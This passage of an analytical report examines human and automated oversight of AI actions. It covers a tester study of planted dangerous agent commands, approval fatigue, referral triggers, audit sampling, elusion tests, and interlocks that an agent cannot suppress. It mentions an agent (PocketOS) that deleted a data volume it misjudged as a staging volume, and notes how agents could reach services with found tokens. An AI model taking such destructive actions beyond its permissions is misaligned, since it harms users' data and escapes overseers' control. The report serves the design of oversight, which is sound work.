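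When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it published a study of how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

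The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
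| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In auto mode, nobody would have looked at the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. The testers refused 6 of them, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few refusals, the true refusal rate for allowed commands could be from about 2% to 11%.

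So the errors were correlated, probably because some commands look more harmless than others to both people and classifiers. If a tester had checked everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The table also shows that the outcome depends heavily on what happens after a trigger fires. If Claude Code had referred the 937 flagged commands to these testers instead of returning them to the agent, and the testers had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137, and 87% of all the dangerous commands would have gone ahead. A warning on the request might have made the testers more careful, but the study didn't test that.

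### How much of it is fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop examining requests after approving many of them. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Ordinary users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of all requests, so the testers may hardly have distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones late in a session.

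Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because unless the vendor chose the moment at random, people who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both. People choose which problems to report, so these counts don't give a failure rate, but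 they suggest that missing reviews cause more trouble than unclear requests.

### What the tester study leaves open

Two choices in Anthropic's test favoured the classifier. The testers worked on unfamiliar code, so they lacked the knowledge that real users have of their own projects. For instance, a real user would often know who owns a job on a shared cluster, information that the classifier lacked in the tests by Ji and colleagues. Anthropic's commands were also clearly dangerous, which is probably the kind of danger a classifier recognises best.

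The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and anyone who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to refuse. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since a low figure for human review supports its decision to make auto mode the default. Its announcement omits the full set of commands and the share of harmless requests that the testers refused, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these biases probably don't reverse it for obviously dangerous commands, but they could well do so for actions that only the user can recognise as wrong.

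### Referrals that come too late

Even an attentive reviewer may get a case too late to do much about it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that the Chinese company Alibaba ran on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that answered routine enquiries, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without the agent. The experiment covered 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were routine enough for the agent.

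Alibaba used two triggers to refer a chat from the agent to the supervising worker. One fired when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, and the other when the customer's language showed frustration. Workers could also take over on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues compared each group of chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start.

| How the chat reached a worker | Chats | Length | Customers who returned with the same issue within a week | Rating out of 5 |
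|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustration | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker took over first | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No one took over | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

(Wang and colleagues give the changes in length as logarithms, which work out to these percentages.)

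Referrals for technical limits took extra time but preserved quality. Referrals for frustration tended to come late in the chat, after the customer had become annoyed. Workers put less effort into these, sending an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical referral. A language model that graded the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of the frustration cases and 58% of the technical ones.

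Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat seems beyond saving. Pay may have contributed, since workers apparently earned a quality bonus only on non-routine chats. But the same pay rule applied to technical referrals, so pay alone can't explain the difference. There may also be less to write when a chat is close to its end.

The drop of 0.93 points probably overstates the harm from late referral. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but customers' frustration wasn't random, so Wang and colleagues matched chats on how they began, including the type of issue and the tone of the customer's first message. A chat that set off the frustration trigger had already gone badly, while its match may have gone well after a similar start. Some of the drop would therefore appear even if the workers had handled every referral perfectly. Chats that workers took over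 early did better, which suggests that timing matters, but workers may also have picked easier ones to rescue.

Ratings fell almost as much when no human took over. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's writing style, because customers returned no more often than usual. In some of these chats, the system may instead have failed to bring in a human who was needed, since a frustration trigger can't detect an unhappy customer who stays polite. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, and only about one chat in six was rated.

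The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups of workers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on matching. Ratings of routine chats were 0.41 points lower in the group with the agent. Ratings of the other chats were 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. A good trigger can therefore improve human work on cases the system doesn't handle. The agent dates from 2024, and a current one would presumably need fewer technical referrals, but better models would not by themselves fix a trigger that fires only once the customer is visibly annoyed.

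### When the model chooses the cases

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared having an AI refer cases to people with having people refer cases to an AI. They used an image classifier, 449 online workers and 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, each with ten possible labels.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
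| People, who can hand images to the classifier | 74.0% |
| The classifier alone | 77.0% |
| The classifier, which can refer images to people | 87.0% |

The classifier referred any image on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The resulting accuracy was close to the 89.9% that a pair would reach if whichever member had the right answer always decided. Weak partners also helped. Only 3 of the 146 people paired with the classifier brought its accuracy below 77%.

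People were poor at deciding what to hand over because they didn't know which difficult images they would get wrong. Their certainty rose with their accuracy on easy images but was unrelated to it on images that most people found hard. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues advised some participants to hand over every image they were unsure about, and automatically handed over such images for others. Accuracy was 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with the automatic rule, compared with 74.8% for participants left to decide for themselves. These gains only brought the pairs level with the classifier alone. In a third experiment, showing people the right answer after every image made no clear difference.

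These results favour letting the system decide when to refer a case, at least if its confidence is informative. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the images, the classifier's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but the classifier's confidence remained useful. The best threshold raised the pair's accuracy to about 63%, though the researchers found that threshold after the fact.

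The participants labelled all 100 images without knowing about any referral, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers the rule would have used, so the classifier never consulted anyone. This method assumes that people treat a referred image like any other and stay equally accurate throughout, an assumption that models of expert drift do not make.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested real referrals with 196 participants, who each labelled 20 distorted photographs. Their model had learned from earlier human answers which images people tend to get right, and it referred an image if it predicted that a person would do better than it would. Participants were right on 84.5% of the referred images, whereas the model would have been right on 60%. A separate group was right on 67.1% of images picked at random. When the model labelled the images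 it didn't refer, overall accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the model referred only about 17% of the images.

Another group received the same kind of referred images without learning that a model had chosen them, and their accuracy was almost the same, at 83.7%. People therefore did well because the images suited them, and knowing about the referral made little difference. Hemmer and colleagues also found that participants with referred images were more confident in their abilities, and argue that this confidence improved performance. But people may have felt more confident because they could recognise the images.

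The study took about ten minutes, so it provides little evidence about fatigue. The task also differs from approving commands in that people have to look at a photograph to label it but can approve a command without reading it, which is an important difference.

### What the reviewer learns about the referral

Reviewers usually see more than the case itself, and may be told that the system was uncertain or what it would have decided. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of this information on 198 people, who judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had referred every photograph for human review.

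Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% of the time when they also read that the model had deferred to them. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the message made people concentrate harder because it implied that the photograph was difficult. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. People did worse than guessing when the prediction was wrong and came without any mention of deferral, and were right only 41.9% of the time.

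People also tended to make mistakes on the same photographs as the model. When they weren't shown its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. On the full collection, where most photographs are easy, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus about 96% of the time. Reviewers' overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on referred cases.

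More recent evidence is less favourable. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to decide on treatment for patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the model withheld its wrong predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results below are for the conditions where the model was wrong or where the study treated its prediction as possibly wrong.

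| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Model's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The displayed predictions may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. Bondi's participants had only one question to answer, so they couldn't make this mistake.

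The additional misses in this study occurred with a nearly ideal trigger, since the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. But all clinicians worked through their cases without AI first, so tiredness or the order of the cases may explain part of the rise from 31%. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed almost no rise, which suggests that training could help, although they also differed from the others in age and profession.

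### Replace the reviewer or send fewer cases

One conclusion is that automatic triggers should replace most human review. If people stop 14% of obviously dangerous commands and a classifier stops 89%, asking people to approve every command mainly creates a false sense of security. A dangerous command that the classifier silently misses then does little extra harm, because a human reviewer would probably have missed it too.

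The other conclusion is that people review badly because they receive too many requests with too little information. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited budget and argues that a system that refers 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that refers five. Suppose, going by the tester study, that reviewers stop 17% of the dangerous actions they see when requests are few and 5% when requests are many. With a trigger that refers everything, they would stop 5% of all dangerous actions. With a selective trigger, they would stop more as long as its recall was above about 30%, since 0.3 × 17% is roughly 5%.

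Fewer requests do not guarantee better review, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a system in which people wrote their own rules about what an agent could always do, could never do or had to ask about. They received fewer requests about actions that went beyond the task than people using other designs, but they approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and 15 had run automatically. The approval rate was higher for each of the same seven actions, so a different mix of requests doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people trusted a request more because it came from a system they had set up.

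Better information is the more promising part of this approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends that requests show whether the user could undo the action. It also warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. That fits Bondi's result, where one extra fact helped reviewers and another misled them. People might also benefit from the reports of effects that Wu and colleagues gave to a model, but they would still have to read them.

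Companies are already moving towards fewer referrals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Microsoft wants only high-impact or uncertain actions to go to reviewers, and that Perplexity and Anthropic both consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Fewer referrals save reviewers' attention but make it more important that the trigger for referral is accurate. The PocketOS agent apparently classified the deletion it carried out as neither high-impact nor uncertain.

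Whether a classifier or a person is the better reviewer depends largely on what information the reviewer has. A classifier is better at judging commands that are dangerous no matter who runs them, but a person can add more when the question is what they meant or which files are theirs, or when the model takes into account that people tend to be right where it is wrong. The tester study is a reason to keep human reviews rare and to give them to someone who knows the system.

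## Screening trials and audits that count missed cases

The vendor in Anthropic's tester study could count every dangerous command that people approved because it had planted all of them, but the operator of a deployed system has no list of which commands are dangerous.

### Why checking only referred cases flatters the trigger

Suppose a system processes 100,000 cases and refers 1,000 to human reviewers, who find that 80 are harmful. If the operator knows of no other harmful cases, the trigger's recall appears to be 80 out of 80, or 100%. If customers complain about ten more harmful cases that the system handled alone, measured recall drops to 80 out of 90, or 89%. The true figure could be far lower, because nobody has looked at most of the other 99,000 cases.

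Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. Doctors need a more reliable test, such as a biopsy, to check a scan's result, and they tend to reserve it for patients whose scan looked suspicious. They therefore confirm most of the cancers the scan detected but few of those it missed, so its recall (doctors say *sensitivity*) looks higher than it is.

In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that estimates the total misses from the patients who were verified. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, it takes the share of verified patients who turned out to have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results, and applies each share to all the patients with that result. This works if the test result alone determines who gets verified. If doctors also pick patients who look ill, the verified patients are sicker than the rest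 and the estimate is wrong. An operator who investigates only complaints has the same problem, and one who never checks an unreferred case has nothing to base a correction on.

### How breast screening uncovers its misses

Breast screening partly avoids this bias, because a cancer that radiologists missed may later cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and its cancer registry records diagnoses whatever the screening result was. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round.

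The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of misses. Some interval cancers start growing after the scan, so no reader could have found them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Some missed cancers also grow so slowly that they stay hidden until the next screening, where they count as successes.

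Lång and colleagues used interval cancers as the main outcome of their Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial AI system, Transpara, scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or higher.

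*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports those on interval cancers and sensitivity. The numbers of interval cancers are derived from the published rates.

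| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | About 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | About 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The group with AI had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Large and aggressive interval cancers were also rarer with AI, though Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

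The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which is 338 of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the group without AI, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

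Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial assigned women at random, so the two groups probably started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably had counterparts in the control group that did not surface within two years. Hernström and colleagues report that the increase was mainly in small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding early, though others might never have caused harm.

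Even two years of follow-up leaves many missed cancers uncounted. If the control group had about 420 cancers, as the AI group did, its radiologists found about 62% of them, not 73.8%.

### Every scan still had a human reader

MASAI is strong evidence that an AI score can direct radiologists' time well. It can't show what happens when a system decides that nobody needs to look, because a radiologist read every scan, and a low score meant one reader instead of two. The trial also tested the allocation of readers together with the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so the marks may account for much of the improvement. It used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the 16 radiologists were experienced.

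In the trial's first report, on 80,033 women, single readers found 36 of the 244 cancers in the AI group. Thirty of these were among the 6,351 scans that scored 8 or 9, and six were among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7.

If the system had cleared scans with scores of 1 to 7 without a reader, no human would have read three quarters of the scans, and the system would have missed six (2.5%) of the cancers that screening found. Those six include only cancers that a single radiologist caught while aware that the score was low. A score based on the image also leaves out what women tell the staff. Of the 440 women whom the single readers called back for further tests, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump.

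*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of a commercial AI model, shows how much the result depends on which cancers are counted. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%, so a test on those cancers alone would suggest that the update had halved the model's misses. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Some of these cancers were probably not yet visible at screening.

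### Chest X-rays that no one reads

ChestLink, which received European approval in March 2022, looks for chest X-rays that are very likely normal and writes the report without a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, describes a test of the system on 1,529 X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. ChestLink cleared 120 of the 429 X-rays that radiologists considered normal, and also 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones.

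ChestLink's recall in that test was therefore 99.1%, yet 1 in 13 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays in the same review, only 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays the system cleared was abnormal. But it missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, so its recall was 67%.

The two results differ because 72% of the Danish X-rays were abnormal and only 0.3% of the Indian ones were. When harmful cases are rare, nearly every case a system handles alone will be harmless, even if its trigger is poor. An operator who reports that 99.9% of unreferred cases were fine has therefore shown very little about recall.

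Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but the evidence is weaker than their pooled sensitivity of 97.8% suggests. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the only large one under real-world conditions was a Russian study that Vasilev also led. It had no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, while most of the other studies had false-positive rates above 20%.

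A silent trial tests a system on current patients without letting it affect their care. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a commercial system classified 63,083 X-rays over 12 months at five British hospital sites. It labelled 12,422 of them normal. Experts reviewed cases where the system and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

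Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% across all 63,083 X-rays, which is equivalent to 0.25% of the 12,422 that might have gone without a human reader. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a similar comparison in which 0.15% of the X-rays ChestLink classified as normal were clinically significant misses.

These rates may well be acceptable, since radiologists also miss abnormalities. But a review of disagreements can't find an abnormality that both the system and the radiologist missed. If their errors are correlated, as they were for the people and the classifier in Anthropic's study, the true miss rates are higher than these.

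### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

Unlike a missed cancer, a wrongly approved payment or a badly closed support request may never come to light, so someone has to look for it. An *audit sample* is a random selection of cases the AI did not refer to a human, which people check to estimate how many referrals it missed.

In the example at the start of this section, the trigger referred 1,000 of 100,000 cases, and 80 of those proved harmful. Suppose the operator now picks 990 of the 99,000 unreferred cases at random, and auditors find that 2 are harmful. Each audited case represents 100 unreferred ones, so the estimate is 200 silent misses. The trigger's estimated recall is

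80 / (80 + 200) ≈ 29%

Without the scaling, an operator who pooled all the checked cases would count 82 harmful ones, 80 of them referred by the trigger, and wrongly report a recall of 98%.

But two findings are a weak basis for an estimate. Finding 2 harmful cases in 990 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.024% and 0.73%, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which the MASAI researchers also used for their confidence intervals. That means between 24 and 720 silent misses, and a recall between 77% and 10%. We can conclude from the audit that the trigger isn't excellent, but not whether it is mediocre or terrible. An audit ten times as large that found 20 harmful cases would narrow the recall range to about 21% to 40%.

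An audit can find no harmful cases even when the trigger has missed many. If a share p of the unreferred cases is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The *rule of three* therefore says that after n clean cases, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For 990 clean cases the limit is 0.3%, or 300 silent misses among the 99,000 unreferred cases, so recall could be as low as 80 out of 380, or 21%. Even if the trigger had missed 200 harmful cases, an audit of this size would find none of them about 13% of the time.

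To show that recall is at least 80%, the operator would have to rule out more than 20 silent misses. By the rule of three, that takes nearly 15,000 clean cases, about 15 times as many as the trigger referred. So many are needed because harmful cases are rare, as with Anthropic's 52 overeager actions. The operator can spread the work over several months, provided that neither the system nor its cases change much.

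An audit of a given size finds more missed cases if it samples suspicious cases more heavily, as long as the operator weights the results to match the whole population. By the figures in the first MASAI report, a random 368 of the scans that scored 1 to 9 would contain, on average, 0.4 of the cancers that the single readers found, while a random 368 of those that scored 8 or 9 would contain 1.7. Some of the audit must still go to the lowest scores, because a production database would score that low if the system mistook it for a test copy.

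The auditors' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they recognise only half of the harmful cases in the sample, the best estimate of silent misses is 400 instead of 200, and recall is 17%. If their errors are correlated with the trigger's, they will do worst on the cases the audit is meant to find.

### Elusion tests in legal disputes

Lawyers have long experience with such audits. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are *responsive*, meaning they fall within the other side's request. A collection may contain millions of documents, so software ranks them and people read those most likely to be responsive, leaving the rest unread once few new responsive documents turn up.

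An *elusion test* takes a random sample of the documents that neither reviewers nor the other side would otherwise see, and uses the share that is responsive to estimate how many responsive documents the process missed. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, says in *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* that elusion testing is joining or even replacing older checks as the industry's preferred method. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, lists court decisions from 2015 to 2025 on how to validate document searches, several of them about elusion tests. It notes that federal courts have not settled what counts as a successful search.

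The main weakness of an elusion test is that it covers only the unread documents. It assumes that reviewers judged correctly every document they did read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, gives an invented example with five million documents:

| | Documents | Share responsive in a sample | Estimated responsive documents |
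|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked responsive | 250,000 | 90% | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not responsive | 750,000 | 40% | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2% | 80,000 |

An elusion test would use only the last row and the 250,000 documents marked responsive, giving a recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. People had read and misjudged most of the responsive documents that were missed.

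Forrest chose those numbers to make a point, but a study by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026 found a large gap between reported and measured recall in practice. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron describes how 24 people and a ranking program searched 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The elusion test found no responsive documents in the discard pile, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had classified them. Measured against the expert's judgements, recall was 64%. The sample contained only 73 responsive documents, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 52% to 75%.

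Some courts have stopped accepting elusion tests, which sample only the unread documents, as sufficient on their own. In April 2025, the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a defendant's plan to rely on such a test and ordered samples from the full collection. The judge followed a procedure from a 2018 case about chicken prices, as another court did in litigation against Uber.

The same gap can occur in an audit of AI referrals. The trigger in the earlier example referred 1,000 cases, and reviewers recognised 80 as harmful. If they wrongly approved another 80, the trigger referred 160 of the 360 harmful cases, so its recall is 44%, not the 29% the audit suggested. But the reviewers stopped only 80 of the 360, so the trigger and reviewers together caught 22%, which is less than the audit suggested. To discover this, the operator also has to sample the referred cases that reviewers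 approved.

Reviewers should judge the sample independently. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that recall estimates are valid only if the judgements are independent, and propose building blinded judgements into the review itself. An operator could do this by mixing unlabelled audit cases into the reviewers' ordinary work, because reviewers who know that the system has cleared every case in front of them may expect to find nothing.

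Auditors should also be blinded to the system's reasons until they have recorded a judgement. The Redgrave researchers later showed their expert an AI tool's arguments on 151 close calls. The expert changed ten documents from not responsive to responsive and moved six more to borderline. Cameron points out that no second expert checked whether the arguments were right or merely persuasive. An agent's explanation of why a deletion was harmless could sway an auditor in the same way.

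## Safeguards that do not rely on the system's own judgement

An audit reveals missed cases only after the system has acted on them. Preventing the harm requires a safeguard that stops the action even when the system has classified it as safe.

### Fixed triggers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines a confidence threshold with fixed triggers, which require a person's approval for every action of a listed type. An agent should consult a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. An agent that is 99% confident therefore still has to ask before it deletes a file.

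A list of actions that require human confirmation works only if something reliable determines whether an action is on it. Software can recognise a command to delete a volume without knowing what the volume holds, so "volume deletion" is a good entry. "Irreversible action" is a poor one if the agent decides what counts, since the PocketOS agent might well have reasoned that deleting a test volume does no lasting harm. *Think Before You Act* (2026) requires human confirmation of irreversible actions "regardless of apparent compliance" with other rules, but it relies on the agent itself to suspend its work and pass on the decision. An agent that misjudges the action may do neither.

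Developers often write such rules in plain language in a file that the agent reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public files of this kind for Claude Code and estimated that only 4.4% of their security rules matched one of the program's built-in controls. To count as a match, a control had to cover the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes it wrong and who must approve it.

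| Written rule | Built-in control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run "rails credentials" | Yes | Claude Code can block that exact command |
| Commit and push only when asked | Yes | It can request approval for the git command |
| Run "npm publish" only when cutting a release | No | It would have to block the command or ask every time |
| Never commit secrets | No | The controls match commands and file paths, not contents |
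| Delete the team only after all members have shut down | No | The controls have no information about who has shut down |

The strict standard makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. For example, asking before every "npm publish" would be a good fixed trigger, even though it would add one unnecessary question per genuine release. When a control only had to cover the right command, file path or web domain, the estimated share of rules with a built-in control rose to between 14% and 17%. That still leaves about five rules in six without one.

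Yan's result shows how rarely a developer can turn a written rule into an enforced one without writing code. It doesn't show how many projects are unprotected, because Yan did not count hooks, which are checks that developers can program themselves, or examine what protection each project had elsewhere. The search also missed about a third of the security rules, and most of the files came from new, little-known projects.

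Unenforced rules are still worth writing. Yan cites earlier work in which deleting one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file, so a developer may rely on a rule without realising that nothing enforces it.

### Referrals that the agent cannot suppress

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a *legal interlock*, a component outside the agent that checks each legally significant action against machine-readable legal instruments, such as contracts. The interlock can allow the action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person, or forward it to another control system. Because the interlock issues the referral rather than the agent, the agent can't suppress or bypass it. If the person approves, the interlock carries out exactly the action they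 approved. A machine-learning component may add blocks and referrals but can never remove them.

At PocketOS, an interlock with the rule "a person must approve every volume deletion" would have sent the deletion to a person even though the agent thought the volume was a staging one. But the interlock would have to control every route to Railway, including commands sent with a token that the agent found. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system that Blycha and colleagues describe, does this by giving the agent no network connection of its own. A supervisor program outside the agent's sandbox checks each connection against a policy and supplies the credentials. Checking connections may not stop an order above the agent's spending limit, because it can use the same permitted connection as an order below the limit.

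Blycha and colleagues have no test results yet. Their simulations are under way, and they call their statements about preventing failures "design claims". The closest evidence they cite comes from two Australian studies that placed a layer of fixed rules around language models. In the first, which scored about 12,600 responses, the layer improved all four models. In the second, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates of ten models shrank from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, so behaviour depended much less on the choice of model. However, the first study covered only advice, which is very different from controlling an agent that acts, and language models wrote the test questions in the second.

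The proposal also relies on several layers of checks. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are unrelated, only 1% get past both. If their errors overlap, so that the second check misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend spreading the checks across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

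### Too many requests and unlisted actions

The main objection to fixed triggers is that they treat all deletions alike. Most of the requests they produce will be about harmless actions, so people develop approval fatigue and some developers switch the requests off.

A rule for when an agent must consult a human can produce fewer requests if it uses a fact the agent doesn't control. Suppose an agent deletes 400 storage volumes a month, and the host's records show that 390 of them have no running service attached. A rule that covers every deletion would produce 400 requests, while one that covers only volumes with a running service attached would produce 10. Neither rule depends on what the agent believes. But the narrower rule would miss a volume that holds only backups, because no service is using it.

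An operator can also cap the number of requests, but has to decide what happens once the agent reaches the cap. If reviewers accept 20 requests a day and the system lets the 21st action through, actions that needed review can go ahead without anyone noticing. Making the action wait protects the reviewers but slows the agent. Blycha and colleagues propose that a flood of referrals should narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. This is safer than letting actions through, although a burst of harmless requests could then stop useful work.

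Fixed triggers also miss any action that nobody thought to list. PocketOS had a rule about destructive git commands but lost its data to a different kind of command. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs an online business under a spending limit and a list of approved trading partners. The agent could follow both rules and still mislead customers about prices.

The alternative is to list what the agent may do and require approval for everything else. This catches unforeseen actions, but it can also produce too many requests for a person to review. OpenAI's sandbox works roughly this way, and in OpenAI's illustration 720 of 10,000 actions fell outside the permitted area. A person who had to approve each of those 720 would soon stop reading them. Fixed triggers therefore suit actions that are rare, easy for software to recognise and very harmful to get wrong.

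### A second measurement on the Boeing 737 MAX

Software can also base its decision on more than one source of evidence. Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but a flight-control function called MCAS used only one of them. When the angle was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines made the control column feel too light in some manoeuvres.

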